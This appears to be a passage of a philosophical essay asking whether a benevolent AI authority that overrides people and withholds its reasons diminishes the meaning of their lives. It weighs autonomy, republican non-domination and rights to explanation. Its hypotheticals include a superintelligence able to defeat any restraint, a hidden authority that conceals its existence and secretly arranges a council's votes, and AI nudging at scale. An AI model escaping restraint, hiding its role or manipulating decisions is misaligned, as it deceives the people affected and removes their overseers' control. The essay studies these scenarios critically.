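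Even a legitimate authority may not deserve full deference. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that Raz's reasoning supports only an automatic but defeasible habit of obedience, because this habit would probably have better results than excluding contrary reasons altogether. A nurse with this habit could question an order that seemed to hurt a patient without rejecting the authority in general.

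### Whose projects they are

Krook draws a much stronger conclusion about meaning. He says that people who lose autonomy cannot determine their own goals, and that their lives would lose any coherent subjective meaning. Many people who fear a benevolent machine probably have a similar argument in mind:

1. Meaning in life comes from projects that are one's own.
2. An authority that overrides a person's choices makes her projects not her own.
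3. So an authority that overrides her choices removes meaning from her life.

The argument shows at most that the authority removes one source of meaning. To show that the authority removes all meaning, the argument would need a stronger first premise, that meaning comes *only* from one's own projects. That premise is doubtful, since friendship and being loved are hardly projects.

The argument also requires "one's own" to mean the same thing in both premises. A project may be a person's own because she chose it, or because she cares about it and carries it out using her own judgment. The first premise is most plausible if it is about caring, since Wolf's theory requires a person to love what she does and engage with it, but not to have chosen it. The second is most plausible if it is about choosing, since by definition the nurse did not choose a posting that the authority imposed.

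People can make a project their own even if someone else chose it for them, as arranged marriage shows. Suppose two people's parents arrange their marriage, and the couple agree without much enthusiasm. Thirty years later, they have raised children and nursed each other through illness. It would be strange to tell them that the marriage is their parents' project. Raz himself allowed in *The Morality of Freedom* that people could lead worthwhile lives in a society where parents arranged marriages and custom settled careers. He thought that autonomy is essential to a good life in societies like ours, where most institutions assume that people choose.

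The example is limited because these parents filled a gap, whereas the nurse had already decided to move. A bride whose family forced her to give up another man would have a much better case for saying that the marriage was not hers, at least at first. If she grew content, we might also wonder whether she had come to love her husband or had only stopped wanting what she could not have. But her parents' silence about their decision matters less than one might expect, because she can find her own reasons to love her husband even if they never say why they chose him. The nurse can find her own reasons to love her ward too.

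Conscription overrides a person's choices more directly. Suppose a young violinist has to spend two years in the army. She may never care about soldiering, and it may never become her own project, but her music remains hers and she can return to it. The second premise therefore generalizes too quickly from one project to all of them. Conscription also shows that an authority can interfere with people's projects without being paternalistic, since the state wants soldiers to defend the country and need not think that she would benefit.

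The violinist knows roughly why the state wants her and when she can leave. She can practise in the evenings and apply to a conservatory for the following autumn. If the army would not tell her whether she would serve for two years or twenty, she could hardly plan a musical career. The nurse has a similar problem if the authority won't say how long she must stay. She does not know whether to buy a house or start training students she may have to leave. The silence itself makes it harder for her to have long projects of her own, and an end date would help her more than an explanation.

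In self-binding agreements, an override can serve a person's own project. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens and survive, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any order to release him. They carried out his plan by ignoring his later orders. A modern example in the Stanford Encyclopedia is a scheme in which employees commit part of their future pay rises to a pension. The nurse might know that she always wants to leave a ward after a hard winter, and ask the authority to refuse her transfer requests for three years. A refusal would still frustrate what she wanted at the time, but it would not be paternalism by Dworkin's definition, because she had agreed to it.

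The second premise is therefore false unless it covers only overrides that the person has not authorised. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "technocratic imposition" and "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher goals. The paper, by researchers from universities and AI companies, supports the aim of building AI systems that actively help humans flourish as well as avoid harm. It warns that this could turn into paternalism if a system had hidden beliefs about values, pushed people towards a narrow set of them and called the result benevolent.

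Consent has limits too. When Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast, he knew what he was guarding against and that they would untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens. Someone who handed every future decision to an authority with an undisclosed aim would not be asking it to carry out any particular plan of their own. Mill thought that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. A nation that voted to obey a machine for ever would be doing something close to that, and would also be binding children who had no say in the vote.

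A weaker argument still holds. An authority reduces the meaning in a person's life to the extent that it stops her, without her authorisation, from pursuing worthwhile things she cares about, and that she cannot adopt something equally worthwhile as her own instead.

### How much the authority controls

The size of the loss depends on how many domains the authority controls and how often it intervenes. If it controls only hospital postings, the nurse can lose the chance to work in a particular city and still keep her friends, her politics and her garden. If it also controls housing, marriage and training, every alternative may need its approval too.

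Refusals affect long projects most, because these need more approvals. Suppose the authority refuses one request in twenty, and each decision is independent of the others. A plan that needs one approval has a 95 per cent chance of going ahead, one that needs five has a chance of about 77 per cent, and one that needs twenty, such as founding a hospice, has a chance of about 36 per cent. Real decisions would not be independent, because an authority that liked the idea of a hospice might approve every step. But if it refused a step without giving reasons, a nurse trying to found a hospice could not tell whether to change her plan or abandon it. She might sensibly stick to small projects, even though the authority had nothing against large ones.

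An authority could steer people without refusing them anything, so counting refusals would not detect all of its influence. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) discusses nudges, which change how people choose without changing their options, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. He fears that AI systems nudging people on a large scale would produce an "autocomplete for life", in which the priorities that direct a person's life are less and less her own. He also thinks refusing AI help is dangerous, because people facing increasingly complicated choices may become unable to act effectively.

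Koralus acknowledges that researchers have struggled to find large framing effects, and that one analysis found no evidence that nudging works after correcting for publication bias. An AI system that knew each person well might do better, but this is conjecture. Steering doesn't always require secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effectiveness. Koralus would prefer AI systems that ask questions and help people reach their own judgements. The authority could do this for the nurse by asking what she hoped to find in the other city, even if it never disclosed its own aim.

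Krook's claim about meaning is most plausible in the extreme case, where a machine decides what people eat, whom they date, how they vote and what work they do. Even there, he does not establish his further claim that no reward could compensate for lost autonomy. He cites American slave owners who said their slaves were happy, and Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. His answer is a good reason to distrust the owners' reports. But the slaves were miserable and exploited, so their case cannot show what contented people would lose under an authority that really served them.

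It also matters which decisions the authority makes. Tocqueville was inclined to think freedom less necessary in great things than in small ones, because people meet petty interference every day and gradually stop using their own will. But Raz's man in the pit has only small decisions to make, and nobody would want his life. An authority that chose the nurse's city but never interfered on her ward would leave her the freedom Tocqueville valued most. If it let her choose the city but dictated the order of her rounds, she would have little control over her nursing.

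## Dependence on a kind master

Suppose the authority had approved the nurse's transfer and everything else she asked for. It would never have overruled her, so nobody could accuse it of paternalism. The political philosopher Philip Pettit would say that she was still unfree, because she would get her way only as long as the authority let her.

### Freedom as non-domination

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, in which being free means having no master. He rejects the negative view of liberty, on which a person is free as long as nobody actually stops her from doing what she wants. By that standard, a slave whose owner never interferes is free. Pettit thinks freedom has to be robust enough to survive a change of heart by someone stronger.

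In *Republicanism* (1997), which Robert Sparrow quotes in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. A party that never uses this power still dominates the other. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. The authority might consider the nurse's interests carefully and still have arbitrary power over her, because nothing forces it to consider them. Domination comes in degrees, so an authority that controls only hospital postings dominates people less than one that also controls housing and marriage.

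Laws interfere with people too, but Pettit thinks that the laws of a well-ordered democracy do not dominate citizens, because citizens can contest them. Sparrow takes this to mean that a government must justify its use of power in terms that citizens accept, and that citizens must be able to stop it if it fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. An authority that explained every refusal in full would still be a master if nobody could reverse its refusals. An appeal board that could reverse them would make the nurse freer even if the authority gave no reasons, although the board might find her case hard to judge without knowing the reasons.

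Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test". Where nobody dominates anyone else, people can look each other in the eye without bowing and scraping.

### People as pets

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence, an intellect far beyond ours in virtually every domain, try to work out how to make it friendly. Sparrow argues that even if they succeeded, we would still be pets. A dog with a kind owner may have the run of the house, but only as long as the owner allows it.

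Sparrow considers several ways in which a friendly AI might avoid dominating us. It might interfere only when this was in our interests, but it would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. It might ask what we wanted and then carry it out, like a civil service. Sparrow sees some merit in this suggestion, but a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to restrain it, so it would listen to us only while it cared to. Even if we were certain that it would never turn on us, it could still do so if it wanted to. We would be free only if it were incapable of wanting to turn on us, and Sparrow doubts that we could build such a system or that it would count as an agent. A machine with a fixed idea of our interests might also come to disagree with us about what they are.

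Asimov's Machines illustrate this last danger. The First Law stops them from harming humanity, but they decide what counts as harm. Pettit requires power to follow people's interests as those people see them, so built-in kindness is not enough. People also need a way to correct the Machines' idea of what is kind.

Pettit's standard may seem too strict. If the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination, an army dominates its own country, since the soldiers could seize power if they all wanted to. Sparrow could reply that the soldiers would first have to conspire, disobey their officers and risk prison, while nothing would stop a superintelligence. This reply is reasonable, but it makes domination depend on how many obstacles the powerful party faces. An authority that relied on hospital managers to carry out its decisions would then dominate the nurse less than one that ran everything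 itself, because the managers might refuse.

Sparrow concludes that if AI research really might produce a superintelligence, we should reconsider doing it at all. He allows that we might sometimes have good reason to agree to become an AI's pets, but says we should see it as a threat and not a promise.

### Luck's comparison with God

Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates Sparrow's argument in four steps:

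1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want to have no master.
3. If we should want to have no master, we should hope that there is never a friendly super-AI, since it would be one.
4. So we should hope that there is never a friendly super-AI.

Luck then replaces the AI with God. God could interfere in our choices whenever he saw fit. We could not overthrow him, and we are not his equals. Sparrow's reasons all seem to apply, so anyone who accepts the argument should also want God not to exist. This will trouble believers, and also atheists who wish there were a God. Luck examines the third premise but finds no difference between God and the AI that would make it hold for one and not the other. He ends by revising the first premise, suggesting that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons.

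Luck's main example is a story about the distant future. A friendly AI gives humanity technologies that make people decadent, and to protect their luxuries they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one version, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops the attack. The second future is better, although its AI dominates people. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, the most we can have while leaving the AI able to interfere when that is right. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children because children could not otherwise have adequate care and intimacy. He grants that this argument does not transfer directly to adults.

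The story is a good argument for letting someone prevent atrocities, but the nurse only wanted to move house. Luck says the good an intervention does must outweigh the loss of freedom. He thinks this justifies stopping a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not stopping a slightly harsh scolding. A dominator who followed this rule might well let nurses choose their own cities. Luck is also not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate us. If it kept its reasons to itself, people could not easily find out whether it was.

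Luck also cites against Sparrow a remark by Pettit that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain a state without domination. Luck takes this as a hint that Pettit might welcome a super-AI, though he grants that the remark may be only rhetorical. But Pettit was worrying about officials who abuse their powers. A machine could be an incorruptible official, but citizens would still need to be able to dismiss it.

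### Whether domination reduces meaning

Sparrow argues that people would lose their freedom, but it doesn't follow that their lives would lose meaning. Until 1870, English law gave a married woman's earnings to her husband. Elizabeth Gaskell wrote *Mary Barton* and *North and South* under that law. Her husband encouraged her to write, but he could legally have kept all her earnings, so in Pettit's terms he was a kind master. Her novels and friendships clearly still added a good deal of meaning to her life. Most people in history have lived under some master, and many of them plainly had meaningful lives.

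Domination can still harm people indirectly. Sparrow says that cats and dogs work to please us so that we will feed them, and that we would have a strong incentive to pander to a powerful AI in the same way. He adds that it is hard to make plans while worrying about how your superiors will respond. The nurse might stop reporting broken equipment in case the authority took it as a complaint, or drop a friend who criticised the authority in public. In both cases she would lose something worthwhile even though the authority had done nothing.

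The authority's silence would make this worse. Gaskell could at least ask her husband what he thought, but the authority does not explain itself. If people knew that it based transfers only on staffing levels, they could choose their friends without worrying about how it would respond. If they do not know what it considers, anything they do might count against them.

These losses come from fear, which a long record of kindness might dispel. But for some people, having a superior would be a loss even without fear. Suppose a campaigner has spent her life trying to win self-government for her town. Under the authority, the town may decide whatever it likes, and the authority has never overturned a decision. But the town still governs itself only by permission, so her victory is only apparent. In her case domination reduces meaning directly, because the project that gave her life meaning was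 to free her town from any master.

### Kahane on subordination to God

Philosophers of religion have discussed people rather like this campaigner. Thomas Nagel wrote that he hoped there was no God, because he did not want the universe to be like that. Before he wrote about AI, Luck and a co-author defended this hope in *Should We Want God Not to Exist?* (2012). Guy Kahane, in *Should We Want God to Exist?* (2011), called the view behind this hope anti-theism and argued that it might be correct. An anti-theist can agree that God would be perfectly good and still think that his existence would make things worse.

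Kahane suggests that some people have built their identities on striving for independence, understanding, privacy and solitude. If God exists, they are subordinate to a superior being who knows their every thought, and "certain kinds of life plans, aspirations, and projects cannot make sense". Kahane argues that some people's lives might therefore lose their meaning if God did exist, in reply to the claim believers sometimes make that life has no meaning without God. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism*, the argument was modelled on Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarianism can require people to give up the things that give their lives meaning.

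Myron Penner (2015), in *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument*, set the reasoning out in steps. With the authority in God's place, and slightly simplified, it runs:

1. If the authority's existence would deprive a person of goods that she thinks a meaningful life requires, it would deprive her of what she thinks is a meaningful life.
2. If it would deprive her of that, it is rational for her to prefer that the authority did not exist.
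3. The authority's existence would deprive her of some of those goods, such as independence.
4. So it is rational for her to prefer that the authority did not exist.

Penner rejects the original argument about God for two reasons. First, people are often wrong about what would make their lives meaningful. Someone may achieve everything she dreamed of and find that her life seems less worth living. The argument therefore shows at most that her preference fits her beliefs. Second, God's existence rules out only *complete* independence, privacy, understanding and solitude. Everyone begins life wholly dependent on other people, whether or not God exists, and most then become fairly independent. Finite creatures could not understand everything in a godless universe either. And a person can have a great deal of solitude even if God is everywhere.

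Kirk Lougheed tried to avoid these objections in *Anti-Theism and the Objective Meaningful Life Argument* (2017) with a version that does not rest on the person's own opinion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Penner's objection about fallibility would succeed only if goods such as independence and privacy could not contribute to a meaningful life, and most of us think they can. Penner replied in *On the Objective Meaningful Life Argument* (2017) that the objective version fares no better than the subjective one. Lougheed later claimed more modestly, in *On the Axiology of a Hidden God*, that people have more privacy without God, even if nobody ever has complete privacy.

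This claim about degrees is plausible, but it supports only the conclusion that some lives would have somewhat less meaning. The nurse does not need complete independence to look after patients or keep her friends. Penner's reply works well if independence means having many choices, since a person can have most of them and barely miss the rest. It works less well for the campaigner, who wants her town to have no superior. The town would still have one even if that superior approved ninety-nine decisions out of a hundred.

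### Whether greater goods make up for the loss

The campaigner might regret what she has lost and still be glad that the authority exists, if it has also ended famine. Klaas Kraay and Chris Dragos argue that if God permits no pointless evil, as Rowe also assumed, any drawback of God's existence must come with something that outweighs it.

In *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, Kahane replies that this argument compares the wrong worlds. God cannot help knowing everyone's thoughts, so he could have avoided invading anyone's privacy only by creating no rational beings. If he did create them, it follows that a world with God and people is better than a world with God and no people, but not that it is better than a world with people and no God. To settle that, we have to compare the goods in each world, including the value of privacy.

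We would have to make the same comparison for the authority, which is only mostly benevolent and guarantees nobody compensation. It might still do very well. A child who would have died of an infection at six may live to eighty, and those years hold far more meaning than she could lose by having a superior. But the child's gain does not compensate the campaigner for losing her cause. A larger flat would make the campaigner more comfortable without replacing that cause. Some philosophers hold that God could justify a person's suffering only by a benefit to that same person. An authority that serves a whole population cannot promise each person such a benefit.

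People might also get the benefits without the master. Kahane (2018), in *If There Is a Hole, It Is Not God Shaped*, argues that the attractions of a world ruled by God, such as cosmic justice or an afterlife, could exist without him, and that the most desirable worlds are therefore godless. Similarly, a machine that only gave advice might find the cure for the child's infection and let the citizens govern the town. If it could do as much good as the authority, the authority's good results would be no argument for domination. But it might do less good, because citizens could ignore its advice.

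### An authority nobody knows about

An authority could conceal its existence as well as its reasons. Lougheed considers whether God might have a good motive for doing so. In a godless world, people have privacy and independence. In a world where God's existence is obvious, they have the benefits of God, such as a guarantee that no evil is pointless, but they know they are never alone. If God hides, they have those benefits and also *experience* privacy and independence, since for all they know nobody is watching. If that experience is valuable enough, God might hide to make the world better.

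But people also value the experience of being in good hands. If God's existence were obvious, the victim of a terrible attack would know that the attack was not pointless, and this might comfort her. If God hides, she may never have that comfort. Lougheed finds no principled way to weigh these experiences against each other, and suspends judgement about which world is better.

The nurse cannot feel independent, because she knows that she has a superior. She also has little assurance that its refusal of her transfer served any good, because she does not know the reason for it. If people's feelings were all that mattered, an authority that did not intend to explain itself might do better to hide its existence.

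If the authority conceals its role, people can keep their sense of meaning but lose the meaning itself. Suppose the nurse has never heard of the authority. She campaigns for a new clinic, the town council votes for it, and it opens. She regards this as the best thing she has ever done. But the authority had already decided to build the clinic and arranged the councillors' votes. The clinic and the patients she treats there are real, but she did not persuade the council, so she lacks an achievement she believes she has.

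Some goods survive this kind of mistake. Lougheed borrows an example from Andrew Cullison in which Sally forms an online relationship with a person she believes is a computer program. The relationship may be close despite her mistake. The nurse's mistake does more harm because it concerns what she herself has done.

If the hidden authority never interfered, she would have won the votes herself. It would still dominate her, since Pettit does not require people to know they have a master, though the eyeball test would not detect this domination. But hiding would then protect her actions as well as her feelings, because she would never waste effort trying to please the authority or abandon a plan for fear of it. How much meaning she keeps under a hidden authority therefore depends mainly on how much the authority interferes.

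The case for hiding also rests on the doubtful assumption that experiencing a good can be worth as much as having it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Hendricks and Lougheed that people could equally experience many of God's benefits in a world without God. By the same reasoning, a false rumour of a kindly machine could be as good as the machine. Anyone who thinks that life in Nozick's tank lacks something should reject the assumption.

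### A master that people built

Unlike God, a hidden machine would need engineers and a great deal of electricity, so some people would probably know about it and keep it secret from the rest. Kahane says nobody can blame God for knowing our innermost thoughts, because omniscience is part of his nature. But a machine gets its information from sensors and records that somebody originally chose to give it. The nurse can therefore complain about the people who put her under the machine's power as well as about the machine.

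The usual defences of God's position do not apply to the machine either. Rad Miksa (2026), in *Becoming Perfect and Other Axiological Advantages of Theism*, argues that losing one's privacy to God is almost harmless, because God would never use a secret to harm anyone and nobody could force him to reveal it. But thieves could copy a machine's files, and a new government could order its operators to hand them over. Miksa also thinks that a creator may have rights over his creatures that they do not have over each other. In a passage that Penner quotes, C. Stephen Evans mentions gratitude and ownership as possible grounds for God's authority. The nurse might be grateful to the machine for her health, but human beings built the machine, and it did not create her.

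Believers may find meaning in submitting to God because they take him to be perfect. Miksa holds that only a perfect being can offer a relationship of perfect trust, and that even a nearly perfect one can offer only a lesser kind of relationship. If he is right, submitting to a machine could not have the same value, however well the machine treated people.

Finally, people may be able to limit a machine's power, which they cannot do with God's. They could divide its powers among several systems, let courts overrule it, or require a vote every ten years to keep it running. If a ministry can turn the machine off, the nurse's real master may be the ministry, and the republican remedies for powerful officials apply. If nobody can turn it off, she is as powerless before it as a believer is before God, but she lacks the believer's assurance that her master is perfectly good.

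## What an explanation gives to the people governed

The nurse has a master whether or not the authority explains itself to her. To isolate the effect of its silence, we have to keep the government the same and vary only what she learns. Suppose the authority refuses two nurses the same transfer, on the same day and for the same reason. It tells one that her departure would have left a single night nurse for thirty patients, and gives the other no reason. Both must stay, and neither has more power over the authority than the other. Anything the first nurse has that the second lacks is therefore due to the explanation.

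This loss and the loss of being governed each affect the size of the other, so we can't just add them together. If a system that only gave advice told the nurse to stay where she was without saying why, she could ignore it and move. She doesn't have that option with an unexplained order. Explanations therefore matter more as an authority takes over more of people's lives.

### Three answers to one question

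A nurse who asks why the authority refused her request to move may want to know how it reached the decision, for example that the system ranked 61 applicants by ward staffing and length of service, and she came 44th. She may instead want a justification, such as that her patients' need for care at night outweighed her wish to move. Or she may want to know the governing aim.

She could get any one of these answers without the others. If a clerk had entered the size of her ward wrongly, she could learn exactly how she came 44th, but the ranking would have no justification. If the authority had drawn lots and found out later that the patients needed her, that need would give her a good reason to accept the result, but it would not explain the result. She could also know that the authority wanted to prevent early deaths without seeing how refusing her helped.

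For Lazar, explaining something means giving an audience information that lets it reach a justified understanding. Feeling that one understands is not enough, since followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, no doubt feel that they understand politics. How much information the audience needs depends on what it wants to do. Someone who wants to build a Lego model of Hogwarts, for example, needs to know how another builder put one together.

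To plan, the nurse mainly needs to know how the authority reaches its decisions. Computer scientists have developed methods for extracting "counterfactual explanations", which state what would have to change for a decision to go the other way. The authority might tell her that a course in intensive care would get her the transfer. Zeynep Pamuk warns in *Beyond Transparency* that such advice also gives the state power over how people live. She imagines a child protection system telling parents what they must do to get their child back, which might include moving house or having psychiatric treatment. The advice helps the parents reach their goal, but they can't question it because they don't know the reasons behind it.

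To contest the refusal, the nurse needs to know its justification. She could take up the authority's project as her own only if she knew its governing aim, as the courier could have done if she had known about the vaccine. She may also want an answer simply because she thinks the authority owes her one, in which case an honest admission of a mistake might satisfy her as well as a good reason would.

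### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model for scoring its teachers and fired some of those who scored badly. The model was complex and its developer kept it secret, so the teachers couldn't find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh compares people in this position to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and eventually executed without ever learning the charge.

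Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanation because they have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is a group of abilities that a person uses to represent her interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. She can have a say in what the rules are, adjust her behaviour to existing rules, and hold decision-makers to account for their mistakes. These abilities matter most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as the nurse's authority.

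On Vredenburgh's account, an interest amounts to a right only if it is weighty, widespread and under threat, the proposed protection works better than the alternatives, and nobody could reasonably reject the burden that protection imposes.

The alternative Vredenburgh takes most seriously is evidence of unfairness without an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. With the same evidence, they wouldn't have known there was anything to complain about, because they wouldn't have known why employers thought the test was relevant.

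Cost is the harder problem. A simple explanation may leave out what a person needs to know, and tailoring one to each person's circumstances may be too expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions explain their rules in general terms and give people free access to experts who can help them use the explanation. A general explanation is often enough. For example, an Australian system accused people of claiming too much welfare because it assumed that they earned their income evenly across the year, which is false of seasonal workers. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could correct mistakes without finding out how the system had handled their own files.

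Pamuk argues that when only specialists can interpret a system, they gain power over both the public and the officials who rely on them. Her concern would apply less to a union representative who answers to the nurses than to a contractor from the firm that built the system.

Other philosophers doubt that such a right exists. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (2023), Elanor Taylor argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations call for something that may be impossible to get from automated systems, and she recommends judging these systems by their outcomes. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg object to a general right. According to the research group MINT, they argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, though explanations sometimes matter.

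Vredenburgh can answer part of this, because she asks for the rules, the main reasons in favour of them, and general facts about what people can do to meet them, rather than for a machine's motives. Officials can often supply those rules, reasons and facts even when nobody can trace a particular calculation.

Benevolence weakens Vredenburgh's argument more than impossibility does. Much of the argument concerns protection against abuse and error, and a benevolent authority commits no deliberate abuse and perhaps few errors. But the nurse would still have to adjust her life to its rules. If length of service counts towards a transfer, she has a reason to stay in her present grade for another two years, but she won't know that unless she is told, however benevolent the authority is. Like Mill, Vredenburgh thinks that people are often the best judges of their own interests. Even a benevolent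 authority might need to hear about those interests from the nurse, and she can't say what it has overlooked if she doesn't know what it considered.

### A just society that nobody understands

In *Freedom at Work* (2022), Vredenburgh asks what would be wrong if the system made no errors. In the example, an infallible oracle tells you that your unjust society will become just within five years. The prediction comes true because a central algorithm now distributes benefits and burdens and administers the laws. The algorithm is too complex for anyone but the oracles to understand, so you know that your society is just without knowing what makes it just.

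Vredenburgh thinks many people will still find something objectionable here, and so do I. Some of the discomfort may come from not quite believing the oracle. She explains the rest with an idea from Hegel, that people are fully free only if their social world deserves their endorsement and they can see that it does. They need what she calls a practical orientation, a considered stance towards their institutions that shapes how they act. It can be anything from identifying with an institution to opposing it, and it is appropriate when it fits what the institution is like. People who can't find out what their institutions are like can't form a practical orientation, and Vredenburgh calls them alienated even if the institutions are good.

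A person who only has the oracle's word could still decide to endorse her society. Vredenburgh replies that an orientation has to guide action in situations nobody foresaw, and a verdict alone can't do that. Suppose a nurse learns that two colleagues have quietly swapped wards for a month, and her job description doesn't cover what to do. If the authority posts nurses so that every ward has someone experienced, the swap may put patients at risk and she should probably speak up. If it posts them only to keep the wage bill even, the swap harms nobody. She can't tell which reason applies if she knows only that the postings are just.

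Vredenburgh's other example is compulsory schooling. The law forces children to spend years in school whether or not anyone tells them why. But a pupil who understands what school is for can relate to her teachers and lessons more freely than one who attends only because she has to. The explanation lets her make her own sense of something she still has to do. A good explanation of the nurse's posting would do the same for her.

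Vredenburgh's topic is freedom, but this is the closest her work comes to the question of meaning. A person might lack an orientation towards the economy and still find meaning in her garden, but work fills much of most people's lives. If the nurse can't tell what larger system her work supports, she can endorse the care she gives each patient but not the system that sends them to her. On Wolf's view, she loses one thing she might have loved, but the rest of her life is unchanged.

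### Lazar's argument from publicity

Vredenburgh is concerned with what an explanation does for the person who receives it. Lazar asks what those in power owe to the whole political community. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Automated systems create new relations of power and strengthen old ones.
2. Even when power serves good ends, its holders must normally exercise it in the right way and have the right to exercise it.
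3. Neither condition holds unless reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether it holds. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.
4. They can find out only if those in power can explain how they make decisions.
5. So power that works through automated systems is normally permissible only if those who hold it can explain their decisions.

The second step allows exceptions when a very great good is at stake. The argument depends mostly on the third, which Lazar supports with a story about litter. A town uses a computer to appoint a thousand special constables at random to issue fines for littering. The computer notifies each one privately and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish that you didn't drop. He can't prove that he is a constable, so Lazar thinks he has given you no reason to obey, even though the town did appoint him.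 If authority comes from people's authorisation, as Lazar believes, those people have to be able to tell who has it.

He also appeals to equality. Constitutional limits give people some power over those who rule them, and secrecy takes that power away. Lazar claims that if you can't tell whether someone is treating you as an equal, then he is not. This seems too strong. A mother who has left her two children equal shares in a sealed will has treated them equally, even though they can't be sure of it until the will is opened. Lazar may need only the weaker claim that secrecy denies people the assurance of being treated as equals, because citizens who lack that assurance can't hold anyone to the standard.

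Lazar's remaining argument is about self-determination. He thinks someone who consults an astrologer about every decision, and happens to do very well, governs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Likewise, a community that relies on a system nobody understands is less self-governing than it could be. He doesn't claim that self-government requires understanding everything, which nobody could do.

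Lazar argues that when those in power show that a decision was good, they show only that they used their power for good ends, not that they followed the rules or had the right to decide. He rejects the objection that human officials can't really explain themselves either, because an official can say which procedure she followed, what evidence she used and who authorised her without analysing her private motives. If publishing a system's workings would let people cheat it, he says the explanation can be given privately to the community's representatives.

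The objection most relevant to a benevolent authority is that most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain better. Lazar answers that medicine is special because trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. He thinks automated power often lacks all three features. But we are assuming that the authority wants people to do well, and it could test its postings in a trial. Whether people would have good grounds to trust it is a separate problem, but if they did, Lazar's answer would no longer distinguish the authority from medicine.

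He would then have to rely on his other reply, that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator just because he is a dictator. That may be so, but his objection, like Pettit's, is to having a master, and explanations alone don't resolve it.

The duty Lazar describes also does less for the nurse than one might expect, because officials owe explanations mainly to the community and need only be able to produce them on request. A parliamentary committee could satisfy the publicity requirement by examining the posting system every year, even if the nurse never learned why she had to stay. That scrutiny would give her a better government, but it would not help her plan her life or make sense of it.

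### Whether rules and appeals are enough

Suppose, then, that the authority partly accommodates her by publishing the rules for postings and setting up a board of humans who can overturn a refusal, but does not disclose its governing aim.

Rules and appeals support each other. As Vredenburgh says of welfare claims, people can't use an explanation to overturn a decision if they have nowhere to appeal, and an appeal process is useless to them if they can't tell whether to use it. With both, the nurse can work out when she is likely to qualify for a transfer, have someone correct her file if it is wrong, and get a hearing from people who have to listen and answer. For most of what she wants to do day to day, this is better than a statement of the authority's ultimate aim, which, even if sincere, might not help her decide whether to buy a house.

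The board will sometimes need to know what a rule is for. Suppose a rule rewards continuous service, and the nurse once took eight months off to care for her mother. If the rule is meant to keep skills fresh, the gap may count against her, but if it is meant to reward commitment to the profession, the gap probably shouldn't. The board can settle this if it knows the purpose of that one rule, even if it doesn't know the authority's wider plans for the country.

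A group of citizens who want to change the rules may need to know much more. Pamuk distinguishes five things officials could justify about an automated system. The right-hand column applies them to hospital postings.

| What officials could justify | What they would have to tell people about postings |
|---|---|
| The decision in one case | Why it was right to refuse this nurse |
| The decision rule | Why ward staffing counts for more than length of service |
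| The measure the system optimises | Why it tries to reduce deaths and not, for instance, waiting times |
| The training | Which records the system learned from, and how well it predicts shortages |
| The effects on society | Whether it keeps nurses in small towns against their wishes, and why that is acceptable |

Most work on explaining algorithms deals with the individual case and the rule. Pamuk thinks democratic accountability depends more on the last three. Her best example is the algorithm the British government used to assign A-level grades after the Covid-19 pandemic forced it to cancel exams. It relied partly on each school's past results. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Pamuk argues that the system had proper authorisation, followed rules and broke no discrimination law, so it met the procedural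 standards that Lazar sets. People were angry about its purpose, which was to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with previous years. Once the public understood this, people protested and two senior officials resigned.

Lazar could partly reply that he also wants officials to disclose the value judgements in a system's design so that people can object to them. But the case shows why publishing a system's rules is no substitute for stating its aim. A student who knew the formula could have checked her grade, and might have appealed successfully, without realising that the system was designed to preserve past patterns.

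Rules and appeals also cannot give the nurse a project to share with the authority. If she wins a transfer on appeal, it only lets her pursue her own plans in another city.

### Storms and prices

Calvin would say that this asks too much of the authority, since people have always been at the mercy of the weather, wars and the economy. None of these came with an explanation, yet people in every century have loved, built and discovered things, which suggests that most people found meaning without one.

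That last claim seems right, so a life can be meaningful even if no one explains the forces that shape it. But people can still be worse off without an explanation, even if everyone has always lived that way. Storms wreck plans partly because people can't foresee them, which is why we have spent a great deal on weather forecasts.

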